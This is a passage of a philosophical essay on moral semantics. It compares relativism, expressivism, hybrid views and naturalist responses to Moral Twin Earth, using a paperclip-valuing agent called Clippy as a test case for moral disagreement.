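He distinguishes relativism from nonindexical contextualism by a rule about retraction, which is what we do when we say "I take that back". After you retract a claim, you no longer have to defend it, and other people can no longer rely on your word for it. His rule is that you must retract an earlier assertion if it is not true as assessed from your present position. Suppose Joey, aged ten, loves fish sticks and says that they are tasty, but at twenty he can't stand them. The relativist holds that he now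 has to take back what he said. The nonindexical contextualist holds that he doesn't, because it was accurate by the tastes he had at ten.

You can retract a claim without admitting that you were at fault in making it. If you have good evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, you can reasonably say so, even though you will take it back if you later hear that he has broken his leg.

Suppose Ann says the test sentence on Monday, and on Tuesday someone gives her the drug that makes her value only paperclips. Both theories allow her to say on Wednesday "One should convert humans into paperclips" and to call what she said on Monday false, but only the relativist thinks she has to retract what she said on Monday.

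The way people retract old moral claims seems to favour relativism, but someone who thinks there is one true morality can explain it just as well. A man who once wrote that there was nothing wrong with bullfighting, and has since come to hate it, will normally say that he was wrong. It would be strange for him to say that bullfighting is wrong but that his article can stand because he enjoyed bullfights when he wrote it.

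The drug case is harder for relativists, because they have to say that the rules of assertion require Ann to retract a claim that everyone who hasn't taken the drug will assess as accurate. They can reply that retracting a claim doesn't mean admitting fault in having made it, and that on Wednesday Ann has only her new standard to go by. But this means a speaker can be obliged to retract a moral claim without having learned anything.

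Beliefs raise a different problem, because we don't retract them but just stop having them. MacFarlane imagines two men walking round a garden. Alberto plants flags with the message that Viola is the loveliest woman on earth, and Bernardo carries a single flag with the same message. When both fall for Cynthia, Alberto has to go back and pull up his flags, but Bernardo only has to repaint his. Assertions are like Alberto's flags and beliefs are like Bernardo's. MacFarlane concludes that for creatures that had beliefs but never asserted anything, relativism and nonindexical contextualism about their beliefs would not differ in practice. So if Clippy never spoke to anyone, nothing it did could show which theory was true of its moral beliefs.

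### Disagreeing without overlooking anything

Ann can answer Clippy with "No", "That's false" or "I can't accept that". MacFarlane points out that these replies are hard to explain unless the speaker is rejecting something the other person has put forward. If one person says "I like this", it would be odd to reply "No, I don't like it". Contextualists who think Ann and Clippy are each talking about their own standard have trouble explaining why Ann's "No" sounds right. Relativists can say that Ann is rejecting the same proposition that Clippy asserted.

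They can say this without accusing Clippy of carelessness. Ann and Clippy both know that they are in w1 and what each outcome involves. The pairs they still argue about differ only in the standard, so no observation or recount could settle the argument. Relativism therefore combines the main attraction of the shared-proposition view with the contextualist's explanation of why more information wouldn't help.

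Kölbel calls this a faultless disagreement, in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. *Moral subjectivism and the semantics of disagreements* (Sommavilla, 2023) presents an objection from Paul Boghossian and others. Ann believes that one shouldn't convert humans, so she has to agree that this is true and that its negation is false. Clippy believes the negation, so according to the objection, Ann can't consistently say that Clippy has made no mistake.

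Whether Clippy is mistaken depends on what counts as a mistake. According to Kölbel, it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from your own perspective, and Clippy hasn't done that. Ann can therefore say that Clippy's belief is false but that Clippy broke no rule in holding it. She can't say that the belief is true, or even accurate, because she assesses it by her own standard. MacFarlane thinks people confuse these claims so easily that it is best to avoid the phrase "faultless disagreement."

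This reply is consistent, but it helps Ann less than it seems to. If she accepts the test sentence, she will also accept "It is a fact that one shouldn't convert humans", and she will say that Clippy doesn't know this moral fact, just as she would on the shared-proposition view. Relativists can say that Clippy has overlooked no facts only if they mean facts about which world is actual.

### Rain in Boston

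Relativists say that Ann and Clippy disagree. Dreier argues that relativists can't show this just by pointing out that one accepts a proposition that the other rejects. Suppose that "It is raining in Boston" expresses a tensed proposition. Bill accepts it at two o'clock, when it is pouring. Janet rejects it at three, when the rain has stopped. Bill accepts the same proposition that Janet rejects, but they don't disagree about anything.

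In an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, he is in Canberra and thinks "Sydney is nearby", while someone in Boston thinks that it isn't. Even if we treat this as one proposition that is true relative to some places and false relative to others, the two thoughts don't amount to a disagreement. Ragnar Francén used this kind of argument against Kölbel, who had said that Kant and the utilitarian Smart disagree about punishing an innocent man. Francén replied that each man's claim concerns his own moral perspective, and that the two might agree about what holds in each perspective.

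The argument is strongest against nonindexical contextualism, which Sommavilla prefers to relativism as an account of moral disagreement. On that view, the speaker's standard works just like the time in the tensed case, so Ann's and Clippy's beliefs are both accurate, as Bill's and Janet's are. It is then hard to see why only Ann and Clippy should count as disagreeing.

MacFarlane has a better reply. He had himself used tensed propositions to show that accepting and rejecting the same thing isn't enough for disagreement, so he adds the condition that the two attitudes can't both be accurate as assessed from any one position. Bill's and Janet's beliefs are both accurate whoever assesses them, because what matters is the weather at the time each of them had the belief. But if Ann assesses the moral beliefs, hers is accurate and Clippy's isn't, and if Clippy assesses them, the reverse is true,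 so nobody can count both as accurate. MacFarlane concedes that this is weaker than a disagreement about the age of the Earth. Each moral belief is accurate as assessed by whoever holds it, which can't happen when two people give the Earth different ages.

This explains why the remarks about rain don't conflict, but Dreier, discussing an earlier version of the reply, thinks it leaves the main question open. We could decide to assess beliefs about what is "nearby" by the assessor's location. Egan's belief and the Bostonian's could then never both be accurate from any one position, yet the two people still wouldn't disagree. MacFarlane would presumably answer that we don't use "nearby" like this. But then something about our practice, rather than the formal condition, explains why some cases are disagreements and others aren't, and we have to ask what it is.

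Dreier invents a game to show that people can follow a practice of making and challenging announcements without disagreeing. A player with a headache may announce "It is throbby in here". If another player, who feels fine, challenges him, he meets the challenge by clutching his head and looking for ibuprofen. People could play this game, but they wouldn't be disagreeing, because one has a headache, the other doesn't, and both know it. There would still be no disagreement if we added MacFarlane's later rule about retraction, so that the first player had to take back his announcement once the ibuprofen worked.

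MacFarlane suggested in 2007 that arguing about relative matters has a purpose, because the discomfort of controversy pushes people to bring their attitudes into line. Dreier objects that I will feel challenged by your attitude only if I already see it as disagreeing with mine. Disagreement is also different from having attitudes that get in each other's way. Suppose two people have headaches and there is one dose of painkiller left. If one thinks that people ought to put up with pain and the other thinks that they ought to take the medicine, they disagree but will get along. They would fight over the dose if they agreed that everyone ought to grab it.

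In his 2014 book, MacFarlane distinguishes several kinds of disagreement and asks which of them a given dispute involves, instead of asking what "real" disagreement is, as he did before. That is a sensible way to compare theories, and it gives relativists a kind of disagreement that contextualists can't offer. But it doesn't explain why Ann should think a belief conflicts with hers when it is inaccurate only by her standard. A player without a headache, after all, has no reason to feel opposed to a player with a headache. In the summary of a 2022 article on his *Papers* page, MacFarlane agrees that the central problem for truth relativism is to reconcile genuine disagreement with the idea that both standpoints are in some sense equally valid.

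Dreier tentatively suggests that Ann and Clippy disagree because their moral claims express preferences that one agent couldn't coherently combine. Preferences have to fit together, so Ann couldn't add Clippy's preference for outcome C to her own without giving something up. Contextualists can give the same explanation, since they accept that Ann and Clippy have these preferences. If Dreier is right, relativists can't claim that a shared proposition is needed to explain the disagreement.

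## The sentence expresses a plan or attitude

Dreier suggests that Ann and Clippy disagree because one agent couldn't coherently combine their preferences. If so, a theory of moral language could start from those states of mind and introduce propositions later, as expressivists do. On their view, the test sentence expresses the same state whether Ann or Clippy uses it, roughly a plan against converting humans. When Clippy replies that one should convert humans, it expresses a plan that nobody could coherently combine with Ann's.

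Expressing a state differs from reporting it. Someone who says "It's raining" expresses a belief and is insincere if she lacks it, but she is talking about the weather, not her belief. Similarly, Dreier explains that Ann must have the plan for her sentence to be sincere, but not for it to be true. Expressivism therefore differs from the cruder theory that Ann is describing her own disapproval.

### Cinema or symphony

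The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* traces expressivism to emotivism, the theory that we use ethical terms much as we use exclamations and commands. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson pointed out that when you tell a man he ought not to steal, you want him to disapprove of stealing. If he only concedes that you and nearly everyone else disapprove of it, you will feel you have failed to convince him.

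Stevenson used this to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when one believes something that the other disbelieves. They disagree in attitude (in 1937 he called it "disagreement in interest") when one favours something, the other opposes it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. For example, one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. The first mentions that Garbo is in the film, and the second that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Such facts may end the argument, because what people want often depends on what they believe.

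But Stevenson imagines a sympathetic man and a cold one arguing about payments to the poor. They could discover every consequence of the payments and still disagree. He thought no rational method could then settle the matter, though the sympathetic man might still change the cold man's attitude by describing the suffering of the poor vividly enough. Ann and Clippy start at this point because Clippy already knows everything Ann could tell it.

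In *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017) argue that Stevenson's account doesn't pick out the right cases of disagreement. Two badminton players both want to win, and only one of them can, but it would be odd to say they disagree. We could exclude them by requiring that one party want to change the other's attitude, but this would also exclude some real disagreements. Catherine thinks Annie ought to stop smoking, and Annie thinks she ought to carry on. They disagree even if Catherine maliciously hopes Annie won't change her mind. Similarly, Ann doesn't stop disagreeing with Clippy when she gives up on persuading it.

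### Plans for someone else's situation

Allan Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003) deals with the badminton players by replacing wants with plans. In Dreier's example, Cleo says that Anthony ought to give battle. She expresses a plan to give battle if she is ever in Anthony's situation, which includes anything about him that bears on the decision, such as his angry mood. Two people disagree when they have incompatible plans for the same situation. The badminton players agree, because each plans to try to win whichever side of the net she is on.

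Ann and Clippy disagree by this test:

| Situation | Ann's plan | Clippy's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Being in Ann's place | don't convert | convert |
| Being in Clippy's place | don't convert | convert |

If Ann and Clippy each plan only for themselves, Ann has no plan for being in Clippy's place and Clippy has none for being in Ann's, so neither row contains two plans. They then no longer disagree in Gibbard's sense, just as a driver in London who plans to keep left doesn't disagree with a driver in Paris who plans to keep right. They may still fight, because Clippy plans to turn Ann into paperclips. But Clippy does plan for others, since it encourages hesitant paperclip enthusiasts.

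It is hard to say what counts as part of the situation. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer imagine you playing badminton without caring who wins. Your opponent would try to win if she were in your place, while you plan to let her win, and this doesn't look like a disagreement either. Gibbard could reply that your lack of interest is part of your situation, and that your opponent wouldn't try to win if she shared it. But if everything in your mind is part of your situation, it is unclear how anyone could plan to do anything in that situation except what you plan to do.

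If Ann has to imagine having all of Clippy's values and deciding as it would, she will "plan" to convert humans into paperclips. She can avoid this by treating Clippy's values as facts about the situation and using her present standard to decide what to do in it. She may then think that not caring about a game is a good reason not to try to win it, but that caring only about paperclips is no reason to kill anyone.

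Even when two plans are for the same situation, we can ask why their difference is a disagreement. Linda plans never to have an abortion and Isha doesn't rule it out. Each can carry out her plan without hindering the other. Gibbard acknowledges that this may look like a mere difference between two people, like having different hair colours. He answers that much of our thinking about how to live is joint. We borrow one another's conclusions, and it is useful to treat a conflicting plan as a reason to reconsider our own.

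But this answer depends on the other planner being worth listening to. Gibbard accepts that two people might reach an impasse, with no way left to work towards agreement, and that there could then be no point in treating how to live as something to agree or disagree about. Ann and Clippy are a very clear example of such an impasse. Ann might consult Clippy about metallurgy, but the fact that Clippy lacks her values gives her no reason to doubt them. So although their plans conflict, Gibbard's reason for treating such conflicts as disagreements doesn't apply to them. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer find this unacceptable, because people seem to disagree about abortion however closed their minds are. On their own theory, people with different attitudes disagree if a project they share gives at least one of them reason to change their attitude, but it isn't obvious what project Ann shares with Clippy.

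Michael Ridge, another expressivist, instead explains disagreement by the advice people would give if they were honest, candid and not hypocritical. Ann would advise Clippy not to convert anyone, Clippy would advise the opposite, and nobody could follow both pieces of advice. This correctly implies that they disagree, without requiring Ann to respect Clippy's judgment. However, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer point out that someone might think a killing wrong and still not advise against it, because he wants the killer to reach that decision herself. We could ask what he would advise if he had to tell her exactly what to do, but that seems to be asking about his plan for her situation, as Gibbard's account does.

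### True, in a thin sense

Ann will want to say it is true that one shouldn't convert humans, not merely that she plans not to. Simon Blackburn calls the attempt to explain such talk in expressivist terms "quasi-realism". The quasi-realist begins with people who have only attitudes to express, and tries to show that they would still have a use for "true", "fact" and "believe".

The quasi-realist can give a deflationary account of "true", on which "It is true that snow is white" says no more than "Snow is white". When Ann calls the test sentence true, she just expresses her plan again. The word is still useful because it lets her endorse things without repeating them, as in "Everything the judge said about conversion is true." The quasi-realist can treat "proposition" similarly. In this thin sense, a proposition is whatever Ann accepts and Clippy rejects, and we can pick it out with the words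 "that one shouldn't convert humans" without supposing that they describe a special kind of fact. Lenman, reviewing Gibbard's 2008 book *Reconciling Our Aims*, says that on Gibbard's view there are no moral facts, except perhaps in such a deflated sense.

The quasi-realist can also deny that right and wrong depend on what anyone plans. When Ann says that conversion would be wrong even if everyone came to love paperclips, she expresses her current plan for that situation.

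So the quasi-realist can say nearly everything that a defender of the shared-proposition view says. He can say that Ann and Clippy use the test sentence to express the same proposition, that the proposition is true, and that Clippy is wrong to reject it. The two views differ mainly about what explains what. On the shared-proposition view, Ann and Clippy can agree or disagree because there is a proposition for them both to consider. The quasi-realist thinks there is a common proposition because their states of mind can agree or conflict. He doesn't have to explain how Clippy's word came to refer to the same property as Ann's, but he must show that Clippy's state of mind is of the right kind.

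Clippy may not be answering a moral question. Lenman explains that for Gibbard, moral questions are about when, and how strongly, to plan to feel certain moral sentiments. Ann's plan might then be to feel guilty if she converts someone and to be angry with others who do. If Clippy plans only what to do, and not what to feel, it has answered a different question. Beddor (2022), in *Noncognitivism Without Expressivism*, mentions this as a problem for many theories, which have to distinguish moral attitudes from other desires. One proposal is that a moral attitude comes with dispositions to guilt and blame. Another is that it is impartial, so we would keep it even if we didn't know who we were going to be. Clippy's attitude might be impartial but lack the dispositions to guilt and blame, since Clippy doesn't care who makes the paperclips or who is turned into them.

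### A plan inside an "if"

The best-known objection to expressivism, the Frege-Geach problem, comes from arguments like this one:

1. One shouldn't convert humans into paperclips.
2. If one shouldn't convert humans into paperclips, one shouldn't help Clippy do it.
3. So one shouldn't help Clippy do it.

This argument is plainly valid. Ann expresses a plan against conversion when she asserts the first line. But someone can assert the second line without having that plan, and even Clippy could accept it. If the meaning of the words were the plan a speaker expresses by saying them, the same words would mean one thing in the first line and something else after "if" in the second. The argument would then be invalid in the same way as "There is a bank by the river, and if there is a bank you can get cash there, so you can get cash by the river."

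Beddor separates two tasks for expressivists, which are to explain what moral sentences contribute to longer ones and to explain consistency and validity. Anyone who thinks moral sentences describe the world can do both with sets of possible worlds. For example, "and" takes the overlap of two sets, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every world where all its premises are.

One reply, which Dreier has some sympathy for, is that accepting a conditional means being prepared to infer its second part from its first. If Ann accepts the second line and then comes to accept the first, she is prepared to plan against helping. This explains the example well, but "or", "not" and "everyone who" would need further explanations.

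Gibbard's solution covers them all at once. He imagines a hyperplan, which settles what to do in every possible situation. Nobody has one, but we can represent a real person's plans by the set of hyperplans that they leave open, much as we can represent her beliefs by a set of possible worlds. If we look only at whether to convert humans and whether to help Clippy do it, there are four kinds of hyperplan:

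| Convert? | Help Clippy? | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | allows | allows | allows |
| no | yes | allows | rules out | rules out |
| yes | no | rules out | allows | allows |
| yes | yes | rules out | allows | rules out |

Only the first kind is consistent with both premises, and it is also consistent with the conclusion, so the argument is valid. Representing sentences that mix planning with ordinary description requires sets of pairs of a world and a hyperplan, which are much like the relativist's pairs of a world and a standard.

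In the case where humans run the wire factories, Ann and Clippy can both sincerely say the test sentence, and both accept the same set of pairs. They agree about what to do in that case, though for different reasons. Their plans still differ for the case where the factories close.

### Three ways to add "not"

The sets determine which sentences follow from which. Expressivists also have to say which states of mind the sets represent, and this is difficult for sentences with "not". We can see why by comparing Clippy and Ann with the staple agent, who has considered conversion and thinks it is optional, and a visitor who is undecided.

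| Agent | Moral view | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Clippy | One should convert humans. | to convert |
| Ann | One should not convert humans. | not to convert |
| Staple agent | It is not the case that one should convert humans, or that one shouldn't. | none either way |
| Visitor | none yet | none either way |

Everyone except Clippy lacks a plan to convert, but only Ann plans not to convert. The staple agent and the visitor have different views about conversion, but their plans don't distinguish them. A set that contains both converting and non-converting hyperplans doesn't help, because it represents the visitor, who is undecided. As Dreier points out, if someone in that state comes to plan against conversion, she has settled a question she was undecided about. But someone who thought conversion was optional and comes to think it is forbidden has changed her mind.

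Expressivists explain disagreement as having incompatible plans, but the staple agent has no plan that is incompatible with Clippy's. So expressivists need another account of disagreement before they can explain "not" by saying that the staple agent disagrees with Clippy's plan, while the visitor merely lacks it.

Blackburn, and later Horgan and Timmons, introduced another attitude, tolerance, for this purpose. The staple agent tolerates not converting and the visitor doesn't. Beddor objects that this doesn't explain why one can't coherently tolerate not converting while thinking one should convert. If tolerance is simply a new attitude, expressivists have assumed the inconsistency they were trying to explain.

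Mark Schroeder adds a second attitude, such as praise, as the object of the first. On a simple version of his proposal, thinking that one should do something is wanting to praise people for doing it. Clippy wants to praise converting, Ann wants to praise not converting, the staple agent wants not to praise converting, and the visitor has none of these wants. The added attitude gives "not" enough possible positions to distinguish these four states of mind, and we already understand why wanting to praise something is inconsistent with wanting not to praise it. But the staple agent may be as indifferent to praise as it is to conversion and still think that conversion is optional.

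Dreier suggests using preferences because they distinguish being indifferent from being undecided. You can be indifferent between two brands of cola, or undecided between a soft drink and water on a hot day. The staple agent is indifferent between converting and not converting, while the visitor is undecided. Clippy's preference for converting is inconsistent with indifference because one agent couldn't coherently have both. This fits common sense about preference, but Dreier admits he has no satisfying explanation of why preferences have to be coherent.

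### A description with a cheer attached

Hybrid theorists try to avoid these problems by saying that a moral sentence expresses a belief as well as an attitude. In an early version of Ridge's view, someone who calls an act wrong approves of a certain kind of adviser and believes that such an adviser would object to the act. Richard Ngo has suggested a simpler view, in which "X should do Y" is shorthand for "X should do Y according to Z; hooray for Z", where Z is a moral theory that the speaker endorses. Only the first half can be true or false, so he doesn't count the whole as either. The "hooray for Z" explains why admitting that Clippy was right to say it should make paperclips feels so different from admitting that Clippy wants to make them.

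This makes the Frege-Geach argument easier to explain. Ann endorses her standard even when she only supposes that one shouldn't convert humans. Her attitude is towards the standard, not conversion, so she can still have it when the moral sentence comes after "if". The beliefs she expresses in the three lines are all about that standard, and the third follows from the first two by ordinary logic.

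It works less well if Ann asserts the first line and Clippy the second. Ann's belief is then about her standard and Clippy's is about its own, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the two beliefs. On hybrid views of this kind, Ann and Clippy each endorse a standard and describe what it requires, but they endorse different standards. Ann's "shouldn't" and Clippy's "should" are both correct as descriptions, and only the endorsements clash, which is very close to what contextualists say. Ngo could also deny that Clippy is making a moral claim, because he doubts that it endorses anything we would call a moral theory.

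### Ordinary sentences, unusual beliefs

Beddor thinks that expressivists are right about moral belief but wrong to turn their theory of it into a theory of moral language. Their main arguments concern belief, since a moral belief should motivate a person whether or not she voices it, and people can disagree without saying anything. So he keeps Kratzer's semantics for "ought", in which the context supplies a standard. A moral sentence then describes the world, and the Frege-Geach problem doesn't arise.

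He changes the rule for "believes" so that, in "Clippy believes that one should convert humans", the standard comes from Clippy's actual desires rather than from the context. The report is true if, in every possibility compatible with Clippy's beliefs, humans are converted in the available outcomes that best satisfy those desires. To have the moral belief is to have suitable desires and ordinary factual beliefs.

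Beddor's account differs from the view that moral beliefs are beliefs about one's own desires. He imagines a woman who wants only to promote wellbeing but whose psychoanalyst has convinced her that she cares only about possessions. She sees a drowning child and could save him, but only by ruining her clothes. If her moral beliefs were about her desires, she would believe she ought to let him drown. On Beddor's account, she believes she ought to save him, because that is what her actual desires favour.

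The account also distinguishes the staple agent from the visitor. Suppose the visitor can't tell whether humans are broken machines, which it would want to recycle, or living things, which it would want to leave alone. Conversion is best in some of the possibilities the visitor takes seriously but not in others, so it has no view on whether one should convert. For the staple agent, conversion is no better than the alternative whatever the facts are, so it believes that it is not the case that one should convert. Beddor can therefore say that the staple agent disagrees with Clippy and the visitor doesn't, because people disagree when one believes something and the other believes its negation, whether the subject is morality or geography.

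But this works only because the visitor is unsure of the facts. If it knew them all, only one possibility would be left. Either all of the best outcomes in it would contain conversion or some would not, and either way the visitor would already have a view by Beddor's definitions. His account as it stands does not allow for an agent that knows everything relevant and still hasn't decided whether one should convert humans. We can surely imagine such an agent, since Ann and Clippy know everything relevant too.

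Beddor's semantics gives the test sentence the same meaning for Ann and Clippy, a function from standards to sets of worlds. Whether they also express the same proposition depends on how the context supplies the standard. If the standard is always the speaker's, they don't, and Clippy should be willing to say, "What Ann says is perfectly true, but I disagree with her." Beddor doubts that this is as bad as it sounds, but he also offers a way to avoid it. The standard could consist of the desires that everyone in the conversation shares after the sentence has had its effect. Someone making a moral claim would then be partly trying to make it true by changing what people want.

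When Ann and Clippy talk to each other, they would share a standard, so the test sentence would express the same proposition whichever of them said it. But Clippy's desires won't change, so they share no desires that could rank one outcome above another. All three outcomes tie, and by Kratzer's rule both "One shouldn't convert humans" and "One should convert humans" are false. Ann would therefore say something true if she told her friends that one shouldn't convert humans into paperclips, but something false if she said the same sentence to Clippy.

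## What makes another agent's word mean "should"

Ann and Clippy can share a proposition or a plan only if Clippy's "should" means what Ann's does. Philosophers have variously held that this depends on the word's practical role, on the things speakers apply it to, or on what causes them to use it as they do.

In Hare's example, a missionary calls people good when they are meek and gentle, while cannibals call people good when they are bold and have collected more scalps than average. If the meaning of "good" came from what speakers apply it to, the cannibals could learn how the missionary uses the word, accept everything he says in a sermon against collecting scalps, and keep collecting scalps. Hare thought that the cannibals would really be disagreeing with the missionary. As Merli explains in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Hare reasoned that people can disagree only if they mean the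 same thing by their words, so the meaning of "good" must lie mainly in commending.

The things a speaker commends then show his criteria for using "good", not the word's meaning. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* connects this distinction with Hare's lifelong concern that people from different cultures, and from different generations of one culture, should be able to discuss morality with each other. If the criteria were part of the meaning, a woman who rejected her grandmother's views on obedience might only have changed what the word meant, rather than disagreed with her.

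In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Dowell (2014) points out a flaw in how Hare tells the story. Linguists usually treat words with different meanings as different words, so saying that the cannibals use our word "good" already assumes that they mean what we mean. Describing Ann and Clippy as speaking the same language, as the worked case does, makes the same assumption about "should". To avoid begging the question, we can say only that Clippy makes a sound like "should" and uses it to settle what to do.

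### Moral Twin Earth

In *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992) and two other papers of the time, Horgan and Timmons developed a similar story into an argument against Boyd's view that a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates its use. They imagine a planet almost exactly like Earth, whose inhabitants have words that sound like "good" and "right". These people normally do what they call "good" and give it special weight in their decisions. Visitors from Earth would take the words for moral ones.

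But the twins apply them differently. In the version in Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Earthlings call an option good when it produces the most happiness overall, and they resent people who choose a worse one. Twins call an option good when they could will everyone to act that way, and they resent only people who break this rule. If someone could save many lives by killing an innocent person, an Earthling would say that the killing is good, and a twin would deny that it is.

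1. On the causal theory, "good" refers in each community to the natural property that regulates its use there.
2. One property regulates the word on Earth, and a different property regulates the twins' word.
3. So, on the causal theory, the Earthling and the twin can both be right about the killing.
4. But they contradict each other, so they can't both be right.
5. So the causal theory is false of "good".

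The fourth line is an intuition, and it has no counterpart in Putnam's "water" case, where the visitors stop thinking that they disagree with the locals once they learn about XYZ. According to Horgan and Timmons, astronauts on Moral Twin Earth who found out exactly what regulates the twins' word would still think that they and the twins held rival moral theories.

Horgan and Timmons also present the argument as a new version of Moore's open question. If we assume that H2O regulates our use of "water", nobody who understands the word will still ask whether H2O is water, but we can assume that pleasure regulates our use of "good" and still ask whether pleasure is good. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, replies that understanding the word isn't enough to settle the question about water either, because the causal theory is a hypothesis about how "water" works, and many people who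 understand "water" have never heard of it. A defender of the theory still has to explain why we change our minds so readily about water but not about goodness.

### The theories at risk

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, analytic naturalists think that the links between moral and natural claims hold by virtue of meaning, and synthetic naturalists deny this. Copp (2007), in *Milk, Honey, and the Good Life on Moral Twin Earth*, describes how Horgan and Timmons argue against both views. They think Moore's original argument defeats analytic naturalism. Synthetic naturalists hoped to avoid that argument by comparing "Goodness is such-and-such a natural property" with "Water is H2O", and Moral Twin Earth is supposed to show that the comparison fails.

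The argument doesn't depend on the details of causation. Horgan and Timmons later extended it to Frank Jackson's theory, since the moral beliefs widely shared on Twin Earth could differ from ours. In *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Freiman (2014) thinks it threatens any naturalist theory that gives moral words reasonably definite referents. Contextualists face the same problem, since the Earthling and the twin could each be right by their own standard. Yudkowsky has to say that the twins are talking about something else if their idealised values differ from ours, though he would probably presume that creatures so like us share our standard.

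Hare's theory can make sense of the disagreement with the twins, and so can the later theories on which practical role fixes meaning. Dowell lists several philosophers who count this in favour of their own views.

Horgan and Timmons also use Moral Twin Earth against a realist reply to Mackie. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, for example in how much pain they cause. Mackie found this dependence mysterious. Realists replied that minds depend on brains in much the same way, and that nobody finds this mysterious. Horgan and Timmons answer that any such dependence needs an explanation, which relies in part on what the words mean. Moral Twin Earth is meant to show that moral words don't have the kind of meaning that would explain the moral case.

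Even if the twins and the Earthlings are talking about different properties, it doesn't follow that either property depends on anyone's opinion. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) points out that Boyd said this in his original paper, where each community would have a subject matter independent of its beliefs, and only the choice of subject would depend on the community. A realist could therefore accept that the two groups don't disagree and still hold that there are moral facts independent of opinion. Most realists don't want to accept this, because they became realists partly to explain how people with different moral views can argue about the same thing.

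### Would the twins come to agree with us?

Merli thinks Horgan and Timmons haven't told us enough about the twins. If the twins' practice were exactly like ours, including how they handle hard cases and settle disputes, they would end up with the same moral theory as us, and Boyd could say the words have the same reference. So the twins must differ from us somewhere. But Horgan and Timmons allow, for the sake of argument, that a single family of properties regulates the moral talk of all humans, who disagree about a great deal. A difference no bigger than the ones between humans shouldn't be enough to change the reference, and as we imagine bigger differences, our intuition that the words mean the same gets weaker.

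He also suspects that few moral views are stable under reflection. Many people think both that consequences matter and that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences, and philosophers such as Shelly Kagan have argued that compromises of this kind are unstable. So the inhabitants of two planets could start with different compromises and eventually reach the same theory.

Väyrynen turns this into a dilemma for anyone who uses the twins against Boyd, whose theory requires the use of a word to become more accurate over time. If the two planets' uses of "good" will converge, both words probably referred to the same property all along, and the causal theory fits our intuition. If they won't converge, and the reason is neither luck nor bias, then speakers on at least one planet aren't approaching the truth about moral goodness. They must differ from speakers on the other planet in the role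 they give "good", the accuracy of their initial beliefs, or the reliability of their methods. Väyrynen argues that once we notice this difference, it is no longer clear that the two words have the same reference.

The second half of the dilemma is less convincing than the first. We would expect people who are wrong about goodness to start with worse beliefs than ours and use worse methods. An astrologer starts with bad beliefs about the planets and reasons badly, but he is still talking about the planets. Väyrynen would say that the astrologer can still be corrected, or that he defers to astronomers. But Clippy can't be corrected and defers to nobody, so if Väyrynen is right, Boyd's theory implies that Clippy's word has a different subject, and no clear intuition contradicts that result.

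Merli has a second argument, for the case where the planets never converge. He imagines our descendants after they have considered every moral theory, including the twins', and settled on their own. He expects them to say that the twins mean something different by "right", and thinks we should trust their judgment over our present intuitions because their moral views are better than ours. But someone can have excellent moral views without any special insight into semantics. It would be at least as natural for our descendants to say that the twins are talking about rightness and are mistaken about it.

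In his third proposal, Merli accepts that the words differ in meaning and locates the conflict in decisions about what to do. After we have asked what is moral, prudent and polite, we still have to decide what to do, and he calls the "ought" of that decision "the last ought before action". He suggests that naturalists are right about moral judgments and expressivists are right about this last "ought". In one of his examples, someone says that it would be financially crazy to take a trip. You could say this to persuade your friends to stay at home, or to persuade them to be reckless for once. The financial judgment is the same each time, but the recommendation isn't. Similarly, the twins might accept everything we say with our word "right" and recommend doing something else.

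Copp had suggested a similar distinction in a paper first published in 2000, where he also admitted that synthetic naturalism has difficulty explaining why moral claims have authority over what we do. In *Copping out on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (2000) replied that his attempt to escape the difficulties only showed how deep they were.

The distinction accounts for a disagreement between the Earthling and the twin, but perhaps not the right one. Two friends can agree that a lie would be wrong and still disagree about whether to tell it. The Earthling and the twin seem to disagree about whether the killing would be wrong at all.

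### Definitions that wait for the best moral theory

Sayre-McCord thinks Horgan and Timmons are right about natural kinds but wrong about reference. We let chemists tell us what water is because "water" is supposed to name a kind that matters in chemistry, but we don't let any scientist tell us what goodness is. When we change our minds about what goodness is, we do so because we have changed our moral theory. So he proposes that "good" refers to whichever moral kind regulates our use of the word, where a moral kind is one that the best moral theory would treat as important.

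On this view, a definition of "good" is a discovery rather than a report of how people use the word. Even if all the water anyone has come across was liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, "water" wouldn't be a name for things that are liquid at that temperature, because chemists don't treat those things as a kind. Similarly, everything people have called good might be pleasant without "good" being a name for pleasure. It would name pleasure only if, according to the best moral theory, goodness consists in pleasure.

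We can therefore explain why utilitarians, egalitarians and followers of John Rawls are all talking about justice, although they look for different things in an institution. Each group is trying, with more or less success, to pick out the same moral kind. The twins may be doing the same. To know whether their "good" means what ours does, we need to know whether they are responding to what is really good, but Horgan and Timmons tell us only which natural property they respond to.

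This view predicts that a convinced hedonist, who thinks goodness is pleasure, will say that twins whose word tracks something other than pleasure aren't talking about goodness at all. Sayre-McCord suspects that most people who find this hard to accept also find hedonism hard to accept, though he offers this only as an impression.

Sayre-McCord also gives a case in which a word's practical role is not enough to give it the same meaning as ours. In his example, a community's word "justice" guides what people do but applies only to whatever fits the existing social rules, which aren't even roughly just. Sayre-McCord says that these people are talking about social approval, not justice. We would still be opposed to them, but he describes this as a conflict in attitude, since they don't care about what we are talking about.

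By this test, Clippy isn't talking about what one should do. Paperclips aren't a moral kind in any theory that Ann would take seriously, and Clippy isn't even making a clumsy attempt to follow what matters. But a scholar in a society of paperclip enthusiasts could apply the same test with the theory that she considers best. She would conclude that Ann is talking about human welfare and has never referred to what one should do. Sayre-McCord can avoid this symmetry by insisting that one normative theory really is the best, whoever is judging. Shared-proposition theorists needed the same assumption to make some plans correct for every agent, and Sayre-McCord himself says that semantics can't establish it.

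### Judging a language that nobody speaks

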